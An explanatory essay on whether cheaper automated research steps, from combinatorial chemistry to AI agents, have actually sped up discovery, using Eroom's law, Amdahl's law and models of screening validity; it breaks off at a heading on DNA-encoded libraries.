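# Whether cheap automated execution has sped up scientific discovery

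## The question and how to tell whether discovery has sped up

Since the middle of the twentieth century, machines have taken over many of the steps in scientific research. Robots mix and test chemical compounds, sequencing machines read DNA, and computers search through mathematical objects and check proofs. In several sciences this made one step of the work ten, a thousand or even a million times cheaper than doing it by hand. Discovery sped up in some fields, but in many it sped up far less than the drop in cost would suggest, and in at least one it slowed down.

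The search for new drugs slowed even as its tools improved. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list the improvements in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related compounds at once, raised the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Working out the three-dimensional structure of a protein with x-rays takes at most a thousandth of the labour it took fifty years earlier. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that the first human genome took more than ten years and three billion dollars, while a later one took a few days and a thousand dollars. Yet between 1950 and 2010 the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, a trend called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards,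 after Moore's law of ever cheaper computer chips).

Drugs are an extreme case of a wider pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) gives an example from his own work. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

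### A laboratory example

Suppose a small laboratory wants an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that removes grease from clothes in cold water. The staff start from a known enzyme, make altered versions of its gene and put each version into bacteria, which produce the altered enzyme. A technician adds a drop of each enzyme to dyed fat and measures how fast the colour fades. The staff then test the best few on greasy shirts in a washing machine.

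Each altered enzyme is a *candidate*, one of the many possible answers that a search examines. Growing the bacteria, pipetting and reading off the colours are *execution*, which means carrying out a research step once somebody has decided on it. *Judgment* is deciding, for example, whether cold-water washing is worth a year's work, whether dyed fat is a fair stand-in for a greasy collar, and whether one odd reading came from a dirty pipette or a remarkable enzyme. AI researchers often call this research taste. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, define judgment more broadly as the ability to evaluate the practical and moral significance of how things are or might be, and include in it sensitivity to context and skill at drawing analogies.

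Now the laboratory buys a robot. By hand the technician tested 50 candidates a week, and the robot tests 5,000. The washing machine still takes five. So the laboratory can still show at most five enzymes a week to work in a real wash, exactly as before. The washing machine is the *bottleneck*, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. (The robot may still earn its keep if the five enzymes that reach the machine are better ones. That depends on how well fading dye predicts clean shirts.)

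The laboratory lacks a quick *verifier*, a procedure that shows with near certainty whether a candidate is correct. The dye test gives only a hint. A mathematician who wants a network of points and lines with certain properties does have a verifier, because a short program can count the lines in any proposed network and immediately show whether it qualifies.

Execution and judgment overlap in practice. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory writes that people who run experiments constantly decide whether the instrument is behaving normally, whether the specimen is representative, and whether an anomaly deserves attention. When a robot takes over the pipetting, the person who used to do it no longer has the occasion to make these decisions, so somebody has to make them some other way.

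Laboratory robots also create new work for scientists. The biologists in *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) had moved their experiments from the bench into an automated laboratory. They described fitting a year's experiments into a month, but also doing a lot of tweaking and programming. They sometimes chose a set-up because it required less robot movement, though they might have chosen differently at the bench. The way they learned about the scientific question seemed to change least. They analysed their results much as before, but with far more data.

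### The stages of a research project

A research project in any field passes through roughly seven stages. Researchers choose a question, propose candidates, make or code them, test them, interpret the results, confirm the finding with a stricter test and put it to use. They often return to earlier stages, for example to reconsider the question after a test fails.

The same researcher carries a project from the question to the published result, exercising judgment at every step, in what *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) calls the craft model of science. Automation splits up this work and shifts parts of it to machines. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes this process as uneven, with different parts of research becoming automatable at different times. The table shows the usual pattern, though every row has exceptions.

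| Stage | In the enzyme laboratory | Usual effect of automation on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Settle on grease in cold water | Small |
| Propose candidates | List the changes to the gene | Large where a computer can generate them |
| Make or code them | Build the genes, grow the bacteria | Large |
| Test | Time the fading of the dye | Large |
| Interpret | Decide which readings to believe | Large for the calculation, small for the deciding |
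| Confirm | Wash real shirts | Small for physical tests, large for mathematical proofs |
| Put to use | Manufacture the detergent | Small |

The savings are mostly in the middle stages of research. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The team notices that no such molecule exists, works out what sort of molecule might work, generates specific designs and then physically tests them. In their view, AI has so far helped most with generating designs, and the main evidence is AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Materials science is similarly uneven. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures. However, checking a prediction still takes heavy calculation, and then somebody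 has to make the crystal.

DeBardeleben imagines a program looking for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The program can synthesise only six, and the instrument schedule has room for two. If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions instead, the schedule would still have room for only two.

### Three measures of acceleration

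People who say a science has sped up may mean that it produces more results each year, more results for the same effort, or results that matter more. These can move in different directions, as they have in the drug industry.

The count of results is the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that this number was some 20 to 30 until about 2010 and has roughly doubled since. *Research productivity*, or results per unit of effort, is measured here as approvals per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending. It fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 and then recovered modestly. The count gives every approval the same weight, although most new drugs bring marginal gains and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 let billions of people return to normal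 life. Recently approved drugs also have fewer eligible patients each, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases, so the doubling since 2010 probably overstates the gain to patients.

Discovery per unit of effort can be measured in more than one way. Agrawal and colleagues divide the percentage growth in knowledge by the number of scientists, a demanding measure they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. A simpler measure is the number of new ideas per scientist. Suppose a field has 1,000 known results, and 100 scientists add 20 a year. Each scientist adds 0.2 results a year, and knowledge grows by 2 percent. A generation later, the field has 10,000 results, and 200 scientists add 100 a year. Each scientist now adds 0.5 results a year, more than twice as many as before. But knowledge grows by only 1 percent with twice as many scientists, so productivity on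 the demanding measure has fallen by three quarters. Agrawal and colleagues cite semiconductors as a real field where ideas are in an important sense getting easier to find even though productivity on the demanding measure is falling.

Importance is the hardest to measure. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish production from progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. But geologists once explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers based on that theory would have amounted to the discovery of plate tectonics. Researchers who study science therefore use indirect measures of importance. One is the disruption index, which is based on whether later papers cite a work without also citing what that work built on. It gives some odd results, such as not counting AlphaFold as disruptive even though its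 creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Taking several such measures together, Narayanan and Kapoor think it is very clear that progress has slowed relative to the people and money that go into science, but they are less sure what has happened to total progress.

### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a new tool arrives and the field then slows down. It does not follow that the tool failed, because the field might have slowed even more without it. The comparison that matters is with a history that nobody can observe. For research productivity the relation looks like this:

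change in results per dollar = effect of the tools × effect of everything else

By 2010, productivity in the drug industry had fallen to about 1/100 of its 1950 level. If the new tools alone would have raised productivity tenfold, everything else must have cut it a thousandfold. If the tools made no difference, everything else cut it a hundredfold. If the tools halved productivity, say by drawing companies away from older methods that worked better, everything else cut it fiftyfold. The approval figures fit all three possibilities equally well.

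The effect of "everything else" is certainly not small. Scannell gives most weight to the industry's past success, since researchers have solved the easier problems and the remaining ones are harder. When the patent on a good drug expires, the drug becomes cheap, and any new drug has to beat it. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and more than 90 percent now. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory tests are poor guides to what will help a patient.

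The rules also grew stricter. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* lists rising standards of evidence and more cautious regulators among the causes of the decline. Scannell notes that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today. Almost everyone would accept some of the lost productivity to avoid treating patients that way again.

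People disagree about how much the tools are to blame, and Scannell himself has given two accounts. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Researchers doing wrong things more efficiently* (2016), he said that either there is less left to discover, so better technology only delays an inevitable slowdown, or researchers have chosen the wrong technologies and now do the wrong things more efficiently. The more one doubts either explanation, he said, the more one has to accept the other. His later essay links the two by arguing that running out of easy diseases pushed companies away from the research methods that had worked on those diseases. That account is easier to believe because it doesn't require a whole industry to have made foolish choices for sixty years.

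Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science runs out of easy problems, because better tools and knowledge also create new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, with easy problems of their own. They think a shortage of easy problems can explain at most part of the slowdown within a field. If they are right, the figures can also mislead, because a tool that creates a new field may barely show up in the statistics of the old one.

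The same caution applies when a field speeds up. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks of a certain kind, in which mathematicians and their programs replaced 192 records between January and early October 2026. The increase coincided with the arrival of new AI systems, but he warns that the historical log is incomplete and that the timing does not establish that AI was the cause. Stronger evidence has to come from comparisons, ideally between similar researchers, only some of whom got the tool.

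### Why AI researchers ask

AI researchers have taken up this history because coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help, are making software labour abundant in their own field. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to company figures cited by DeBardeleben. Some people expect AI research to speed up many times over as a result. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, observes that almost every stage of software work, including testing, takes place inside a computer, and Jones's model allows for enormous gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work. Others expect the pace to depend on whatever stays scarce. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points to human judgment, which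 people have to apply one decision at a time while computers work in parallel. DeBardeleben adds computing power, which is finite even when a whole project can be done on a computer. Forecasts for science in general differ just as widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The economist Daron Acemoglu left such effects out of his ten-year forecast because he thought large advances of that sort were unlikely within the decade.

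## What making one step cheaper does to the whole process

These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters make different assumptions about how much a saving in one step saves across the whole project. Simple arithmetic, mostly with numbers from the enzyme laboratory, can show how much the forecasts depend on those assumptions.

### The steps that stay slow

Suppose an enzyme project takes 100 days, and the staff spend 50 of them making and testing candidates. If a robot does that part ten times as fast, those 50 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast robot would leave the other 50 days, so automating this step can at most double the project's speed.

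In general, if a share s of the project's time becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However large k becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − s). Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the claim that many processors working in parallel would make computers enormously faster. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and these seemed to need to run one after another. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, which limited the overall speedup to five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, and later writers supplied the formula.

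According to the formula, AI tools that speed up only a small part of the work have a limited effect on the whole project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses the example of an imaginary chip-design project in which engineers spend a fifth of their time generating designs. An AI system that does this 20 times faster speeds up the project only 1.235 times, and even one that did it instantly would speed it up only 1.25 times. Blekhman applies the same reasoning to biomedicine in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens it by less than 5 percent. The researchers still wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, many months for mice with the right genes and often years to recruit patients.

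Blekhman's best example is a start-up called Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules, drug design, is AI. To reach that speed, the company also worked on the slow steps by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

Speeding up most of a project can make it much faster, but the steps that stay slow limit the gain. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) takes maximum speed-ups from optimistic scenarios in the literature, about 100-fold for mental tasks and 25-fold for physical ones. At those rates, a project that originally divided its time evenly between the two would run 40 times as fast. But if a tenth of the original time was spent on something AI cannot speed up, such as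 waiting for an ethics committee, the overall speed-up would drop to about 8-fold.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps follow one another and that the project stays the same size, and neither is quite true of research. Scientists waiting for one grant usually work on something else, and a busy laboratory runs several projects at once. If a laboratory can test candidates for 10 projects a year and run washing trials for 30, making testing ten times faster lets it finish 30 projects a year instead of 10, although each individual project speeds up by much less than threefold. Another tenfold improvement in testing would not increase output, because the laboratory could still run washing trials for only 30 projects a year.

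Projects also grow when the tools improve. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three programs at Sandia National Laboratories that spent only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their time on sequential work. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times on a machine with 1,024 processors, but Gustafson's team reported more than 1,000. They had made the problems larger to suit the machine, as its users normally would, and the sequential part had hardly grown.

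The enzyme laboratory could likewise keep the project at 100 days, spend 50 of them on testing as before, and test ten times as many enzymes. The technician would have needed 550 days to do the same work, so by this measure the laboratory works 5.5 times as fast, rather than 1.8 times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both calculations to people working with AI agents. Extra agents do not help with the novel part of a task, where a person has to think, but they can handle more routine problems in the same time.

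Whether ten times as many tested enzymes means better enzymes is another matter.

### The return on more candidates

Suppose that the laboratory scores each enzyme by how much grease it removes and, for now, that the test measures this perfectly. The scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of the enzymes score between 40 and 60.

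The best of 50 enzymes will typically lie 2.25 standard deviations above the average, at 72 or 73, and the best of 5,000 about 3.7 above it, at 87. Another hundredfold increase raises the best score by less. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put the best of 10,000 at 3.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million lies about 4.86 above it. The laboratory would have to do 990,000 more tests to raise its best score from 88.5 to 98.6.

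When the quality of candidates follows a bell curve, very good ones become rare very quickly further along the curve, so testing more candidates improves the best one only slowly. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives a formula showing that the expected best of N candidates grows roughly as the square root of twice the natural logarithm of N. The best of 10,000 candidates is expected to be 3.85 standard deviations above average, and doubling that lead to 7.7 would take something like 80 trillion candidates.

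### When the test is only a hint

The dye test is an imperfect measure of how well an enzyme will work on shirts. An enzyme can score highest because it is good, because it happens to suit the dye, or because somebody pipetted a little too much of it. In a large batch, all three usually contribute to the top score.

*Predictive validity* is how closely a cheap test ranks candidates as the final, expensive test would. Here it is a correlation, r, where 0 means that the cheap test is useless and 1 that it ranks the candidates perfectly. If both sets of results follow bell curves, the candidate with the top test score is on average only r times as far above the average in true quality:

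expected true quality of the winner = r × expected best score

If scores on the dye test have a correlation of 0.5 with performance on shirts, the winner among 10,000 enzymes scores 3.852 standard deviations above average on the test and will turn out about 1.93 above average on shirts. Now suppose the laboratory tests a million enzymes by shrinking the test to a tiny droplet, which imitates a wash slightly less well, and the correlation falls to 0.4. The winner then scores 4.864 on the test and 1.95 on shirts. Running a hundred times as many tests has raised the winner's result on shirts from 69.3 to 69.5 grease points.

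If the laboratory had instead used a test that imitated a wash more closely, and this had raised the correlation to 0.6, the winner among the original 10,000 enzymes would have come out at 2.31. Matching that with the old test would have required nearly 300,000 enzymes.

The top scorer on the cheap test is also rarely the best candidate. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, with 193 candidates the correlation between the two tests must be about 0.92 for an even chance that the same candidate comes first on both. With a million candidates, that hardly ever happens, even at 0.95. But a laboratory needs a good enzyme rather than the best one in the batch, and the expected quality of its choice still rises with the number tested.

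### The Scannell and Bosley model

Laboratories usually send a group of candidates to the next stage, and they want to know how many are good. Scannell and Bosley built a model of drug research to answer this. In the model, each candidate has a score on a cheap test and a result on a later, more definitive reference test. The ultimate reference test is approval by the drug regulator. Results on the cheap test and the reference test follow a joint bell curve with correlation r.

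The model then has two thresholds. Candidates that score above the decision threshold on the cheap test go forward, and those above the reference threshold are truly good. Stricter regulators and better existing drugs raise the reference threshold.

Take 1,000 candidates of which 100 are truly good, and a test with a correlation of 0.9 that passes the top 100. About 71 of those that pass are good (true positives) and 29 are not (false positives). The test has also rejected 29 good candidates (false negatives) and 871 bad ones (true negatives). The share of passing candidates that are good, here 71 percent, is the *positive predictive value*:

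positive predictive value = P(above both thresholds) / P(above the decision threshold)

The laboratory started with 1 good candidate for every 9 bad ones. The test passed 71 percent of the good ones and about 3 percent of the bad ones, leaving 71 good for every 29 bad. This improved the odds that a candidate was good about 22-fold. Each further test multiplies those odds by the share of good candidates it passes divided by the share of bad ones it passes.

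In this model, the benefit of higher throughput is that a company can set a higher threshold for which compounds pass. A company that can afford to take 100 compounds forward will pass the top 1 in 100 if it tests 10,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 if it tests 100,000.

How much the pickiness helps depends on the correlation and on the *base rate*, the share of candidates that are truly good before any testing. Putting round numbers into Scannell and Bosley's formula gives these shares of good candidates among those that pass:

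| Cheap test | If 1 in 100 candidates is good | If 1 in 100,000 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.5, passes the top 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 0.16% |
| Correlation 0.5, passes the top 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 0.45% |
| Correlation 0.6, passes the top 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 0.31% |

When 1 candidate in 100 is good, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps as much as a tenfold increase in throughput, and it helps more when the test is poorer. If the correlation is only 0.2, about 5 percent of the top 1 in 1,000 candidates are good. A hundredfold increase in throughput raises this to 7 percent, while improving the correlation to 0.3 raises it to 8 percent. Scannell and Bosley's central finding is that a change of 0.1 in correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in throughput. They add that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small, or would have no way to know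 about it.

The finding holds over much but not all of the range they examined. In the right-hand column of the table, tenfold throughput helps more than the better test, because good candidates are so rare that the laboratory gains a lot by looking only at extreme scores. Even so, more than 99 percent of the candidates the laboratory passes are bad. As standards in a field of medicine rise and good candidates become rarer, the same tests will seem to work less well.

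Companies rarely rely on one test, so Scannell and Bosley also compared chains of them. They assumed that a tenth of the candidates are good and set each test's threshold at a score that a tenth of the original candidates reach. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 find one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. The single test also lets through a smaller proportion of bad candidates than either chain. Four tests with correlations of 0.3 find one good candidate for about every 739 screened, and about half of the candidates that pass are still bad.

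In these chains, the tests resemble one another as closely as they resemble the reference. Less similar tests work better together, because a bad candidate that passes one is less likely to pass the next. The company then has to screen more candidates, though, because few do well on every test. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if its results mostly repeat the first test's and are only weakly related to the reference. So agreement between two laboratory tests is weak evidence that either predicts what will happen in patients.

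All these results come from calculation rather than records of real drug projects. Scannell and Bosley assumed bell curves, but when they tried other distributions, the results were sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different in predictable ways. They chose numbers to suit early drug research, where at most a tenth of candidates pass and at most a tenth would succeed. The figures would be different for late clinical trials. Scannell and Bosley also did not consider how to start with a better set of candidates, which would improve the odds before the first test.

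Only one of their results comes from a random simulation. They invented a large set of disease models, such as an animal with an induced illness. Each model responded partly to what matters in patients and partly to its own quirks. They then tested 400 imaginary drug candidates on each model, with added noise. The models that better predicted results in patients also tended to give more repeatable results. So if researchers solve the diseases that have good models and move on to the others, their experiments should also become harder to reproduce.

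The model makes it plausible that falling validity cancelled the gains from faster testing in the drug industry, but it cannot show that this happened, because nobody has a good series of correlations to put into it. Measuring one precisely would mean giving many untested compounds to people. Scannell and Bosley call any such figure an educated guess at best, and they suspect that this uncertainty distorts what companies do. A manager can count the compounds tested each week and report the total to superiors, but has no comparable number for validity.

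### Tools that reach only part of the problem

AI agents may be very good at finding some improvements and unable to find others, unlike the cheap tool discussed so far, which could examine any candidate. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare these agents to an apple-picking robot that is cheap and fast but can't reach the top of the tree. Both work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

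In the model the apples are possible improvements to, say, a piece of software. People can reach all of them, and agents can reach a share λ. The more of the tree somebody has already picked, the harder it is to find another apple. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, then

apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

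The left-hand term represents the easier discoveries, which both can make, and the right-hand term represents the harder ones, where spending on agents makes no difference.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (in the formula, λ = 0.5, r_A = 10 and r_H = 1, with spending in millions of dollars). The shares of apples picked are then:

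| Spending | People alone | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 18% | 43% |
| $0.7 million | 50% | 50% |
| $2 million | 86% | 50% |

The agents take a wide lead at first, and anyone who stopped the comparison at $0.2 million would conclude that they were better than people at the whole job. They then run out of improvements they are able to make. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both people and agents have attempted.

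A sensible manager would use both, starting with the agents and switching to people when another dollar spent on people would pick as many apples as another dollar spent on agents. With these numbers, that happens after $220,000, when the agents have picked 44 percent of the apples. Picking that many with people would have cost $590,000. From then on, each dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without the agents. Picking 90 percent of the apples costs $1.93 million in all, only 16 percent less than the $2.3 million it would cost with people alone, even though the agents are ten times as fast.

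The apple-picking model differs from the usual economic models of AI research, in which AI either makes every researcher more productive or replaces researchers, and progress speeds up and stays faster. In the apple-picking model, a new agent produces a one-time jump in progress. After that, further progress has to come from people or from an agent that can solve problems the earlier one couldn't.

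The apple-picking example also shows why two agents may not be worth two people. Spending $0.2 million on agents picks 43 percent of the apples, and spending the same again adds only 6 percentage points. The same two amounts spent on people pick 18 percent and then another 15 percentage points. Cunningham and Shetty tentatively judge that agents in March 2026 could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a professional could in about a week (elsewhere in the same note they say around a month), but running the agent twice does not give two weeks of work.

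The model's weakness is that it defines an apple as low if an agent can pick it. It therefore cannot predict where the agents will stop, and researchers can learn λ only by watching the agents level off. The model also leaves out the cost of running experiments, the help that AI gives to people who stay in charge, and the chance that a human discovery opens up new work for agents. Such discoveries would keep the agents useful for longer than the table suggests, while expensive experiments would slow both people and agents.

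### When a cheap step brings a large speed-up

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up some steps of a project can make the whole project run ten times as fast only if those steps originally took more than 90 percent of its time. If they took 99 percent and became a thousand times faster, the project would run about 91 times as fast. Research done entirely on a computer comes closest to this, provided the computations are short.

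Having many more candidates helps when a few are enormously better than the rest, a pattern found in wealth but not in height. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes the log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The best of 10,000 draws from it is about 50, and the best of a million would be more than 130. A San José State University page describes an even more uneven distribution, in which the expected best rises almost in proportion to the number of draws. Researchers usually don't know beforehand which kind of distribution they will be searching.

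Testing many more candidates also helps a lot when researchers need only one success and can recognise it. If one candidate in a million is a counterexample to a conjecture, a search of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of finding one, and a search of a million has a 63 percent chance. This holds even if the millionth candidate is hardly better on average than the ten-thousandth.

To recognise the successful candidate, researchers need a test whose correlation with the truth is close to 1 and stays there as the test gets cheaper. Scannell and Bosley found that higher throughput helps most when this correlation is high and good candidates are very rare. A verifier, such as the mathematician's checking program, has the required correlation. It also removes the slow confirmation stage at the end of a project, which raises the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speedup.

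In the apple-picking model, agents bring a large gain when they can reach nearly everything worth finding, and they can also do so by improving their successors. If an agent finds improvements to AI software that make the next agent taller, that agent can reach new apples and make its own successor taller still. Cunningham and Shetty find that this progress sustains itself without people only if there are enough apples just above the current agent's reach. Each doubling of an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time, has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. Cunningham and Shetty offer this part of the model only as a proof of concept and have not measured how many apples there are at that height.

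## Combinatorial chemistry and the cheap making of compounds

At the start of the 1990s, drug companies were short of new molecules to test. Medicinal chemists, who design and make possible drugs, worked on one compound at a time. They joined two pieces in a flask, separated out the product and checked it before using it in the next reaction. According to Drug Discovery Online (1999), each chemist made 25 to 100 compounds a year. Each compound cost $5,000 to $7,000, according to Down To Earth's *Taking a short cut*. By the end of the decade, a robot could test as many as 100,000 samples a day, a rate at which a year's output from 100 chemists making 50 compounds each would take a little over an hour to test.

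### Split-and-pool synthesis

Combinatorial chemistry joins a limited set of parts in every possible combination. The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka invented its most productive form, split-and-pool synthesis, to make peptides, short chains of amino acids. The molecules grow on tiny plastic beads, so the chemist can rinse away unused ingredients after each reaction.

Suppose a chemist has 100 building blocks and wants every chain of three. The chemist divides the beads among 100 vessels and adds a different block to each, which gives 100 compounds. The chemist then mixes all the beads in one pot and divides them among the 100 vessels again, so that each vessel holds beads with every possible first block. Adding a different second block to each vessel gives 100 × 100, or 10,000 compounds, and a third round gives a million.

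The chemist has run only 300 reactions. Making the same compounds separately, at three reactions each, would have taken three million. In general, n rounds with b blocks give bⁿ compounds from n × b reactions, so a fourth round would bring the total to 100 million for another 100 reactions. Each bead visits one vessel per round and therefore carries many copies of a single compound. (The chemist needs more than a million beads, because they scatter at random. With three million, about 5 percent of the combinations would be missing.)

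Scannell and Bosley roughly estimate that combinatorial chemistry raised a chemist's yearly output perhaps 800-fold. That means 40,000 compounds a year if the chemist used to make 50, but if the chemist used to make 25, reaching 40,000 would be a 1,600-fold rise. Pharmacopeia, a company that made combinatorial libraries, made the sales claim of 100,000 compounds per chemist at no more than a few dollars each, or 2,000 times the old output of 50. The multiple also depends heavily on what one counts, because a million compounds mixed together in a pot are much less useful than a million in labelled tubes.

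### What the first libraries contained

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes for Chemistry World, recalls someone seriously trying to persuade him that combinatorial chemistry would replace all of medicinal chemistry. Companies bought or built libraries of hundreds of thousands of compounds and tested them for hits, compounds that show activity in a first test, but this produced very little. Lowe reports that hit rates were significantly lower than for the collections companies' own chemists had built over the years, and that many of the hits did not hold up when checked again.

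Impurity was one reason. A chemist who makes a single compound can purify it after every reaction, but rinsing a bead removes only the loose ingredients and leaves any half-finished molecules attached. If each of three reactions works on 80 percent of the molecules, only about half the molecules on the bead end up as the intended compound.

Mixtures caused a different problem, because nothing on a bead recorded which vessels it had visited. To identify an active compound, chemists kept the 100 vessels separate after the third round, so that each held 10,000 compounds with the same known third block, and tested the 100 mixtures. They then remade the compounds from the most active mixture as 100 smaller mixtures, each with a known second block, and tested those. A last round of 100 single compounds should then have identified the most active one, after 300 tests in all.

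In practice, the activity often faded as chemists narrowed a mixture down to single compounds. Suppose one mixture contains a single strong compound that contributes 500 units of activity, and another contains 1,000 weak ones that contribute one unit each. The second mixture scores higher, so the chemist follows it up, but none of its compounds is strong enough to be useful.

The compounds were also poor. György Dormán, a former chief scientific officer of the Hungarian library maker ComGenex, lists their faults in *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (Nachrichten aus der Chemie, 2022). Most suppliers relied on the same few easy reactions, so their libraries resembled one another and covered little of the range of possible molecules. Many compounds were flat and greasy. Greasy molecules tend to dissolve poorly in water, and these often could not cross cell membranes either.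 Lowe adds that some of the later reactions, which joined several components at once, tended to give "large, ugly structures" that few chemists wanted to work on.

Near-identical compounds also weaken the already modest statistical case for large libraries, because a library of a million variants of a few basic structures behaves more like a much smaller one.

### The count of approved drugs

In *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, Newman and Cragg (2020) traced the origins of 1,881 drugs that regulators around the world approved between January 1981 and September 2019. In the summary, they count two that came from combinatorial chemistry from the start, and call one of these "a little speculative". In the main text, they list three. Sorafenib, a treatment for kidney cancer, won US approval in 2005, and ataluren won European approval in 2014. The third,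 the cancer drug vemurafenib, came from a related method in which chemists find small fragments that bind to a protein and build them up into a drug.

Two or three out of 1,881 is less than 0.2 percent, but the criterion is strict. Newman and Cragg exclude every drug for which chemists found the starting molecule some other way and then used combinatorial methods to improve it. They can count only the origins that companies have made public. The 1,881 also include vaccines and large proteins, which nobody was trying to make by this route. Newman and Cragg describe combinatorial chemistry as "without par" for improving a molecule once somebody has found an active one, even though they specialize in medicines from nature and want more research on them, which might lead them to undervalue a rival approach.

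### Smaller libraries and drug-likeness rules

Dormán reports that by 2000 most chemists who made libraries had given up mixtures for parallel synthesis, in which many reactions run side by side in separate vessels and each yields one compound. This method can't multiply compounds as split-and-pool does, since a thousand compounds need a thousand vessels. But the compounds are purer and their identities are known, and chemists can use thousands of well-understood reactions that work in solution. Newman and Cragg describe a lasting shift to focused collections of about 100 to 3,000 compounds, often modelled on natural molecules. One library in their survey had only 96 compounds, all built around the same chemical core, and yielded a potent and selective inhibitor of its target enzymes.

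Chemists also began to reject molecules before making them. The best-known filter is the rule of five, which Christopher Lipinski and his colleagues at Pfizer published in 1997. It warns that the body will probably absorb a swallowed drug poorly if the molecule breaks more than one of these limits:

- a molecular weight of 500, about 28 times that of water
- a greasiness (log P) of 5, at which the molecule is 100,000 times as concentrated in an oily alcohol as in the water beneath it
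- five hydrogen-bond donors, which are hydrogen atoms that attract water
- ten hydrogen-bond acceptors, the atoms that attract water's hydrogens

The later Veber rules added limits on how floppy a molecule is and how much of its surface is electrically polar.

A computer can apply these rules to a million proposed molecules at almost no cost, but they are only a rough guide. Lipinski exempted natural products and any molecule that the body actively carries into cells. Newman and Cragg cite a review by chemists at the drug company AbbVie of twelve drugs that US regulators approved between 2014 and 2016. All twelve work when swallowed, but their molecular weights run from 531 to 894, so a company that applied the weight limit strictly would have rejected them all.

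The main defence of combinatorial chemistry is also based on parallel synthesis. The argument is that combinatorial chemistry became ordinary practice and so no longer gets the credit. Dormán supports part of this, saying that the word "combinatorial" became taboo and chemists renamed the work "high-throughput synthesis". *The Contribution of Combinatorial Chemistry to Lead Generation* gives eleven examples in which the methods helped chemists find or improve promising molecules. Whether such cases count as combinatorial chemistry depends partly on how the term is defined. Lowe would not call a series of focused variants true combinatorial chemistry, even though chemists make them with the same techniques.

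The defence is convincing for improving molecules already known to be active. Their close relatives are much more likely to be active than molecules picked at random, so making a hundred of them at once is a sensible use of a robot. However, eleven chosen successes cannot show how much time this saves, and finding the best variant faster does not shorten clinical trials. The defence also does not support the original promise that huge, diverse libraries would supply the starting points for new drugs. Newman and Cragg counted those starting points, and the total is small even if company secrecy hides several times as many as they found.

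### DNA-encoded libraries

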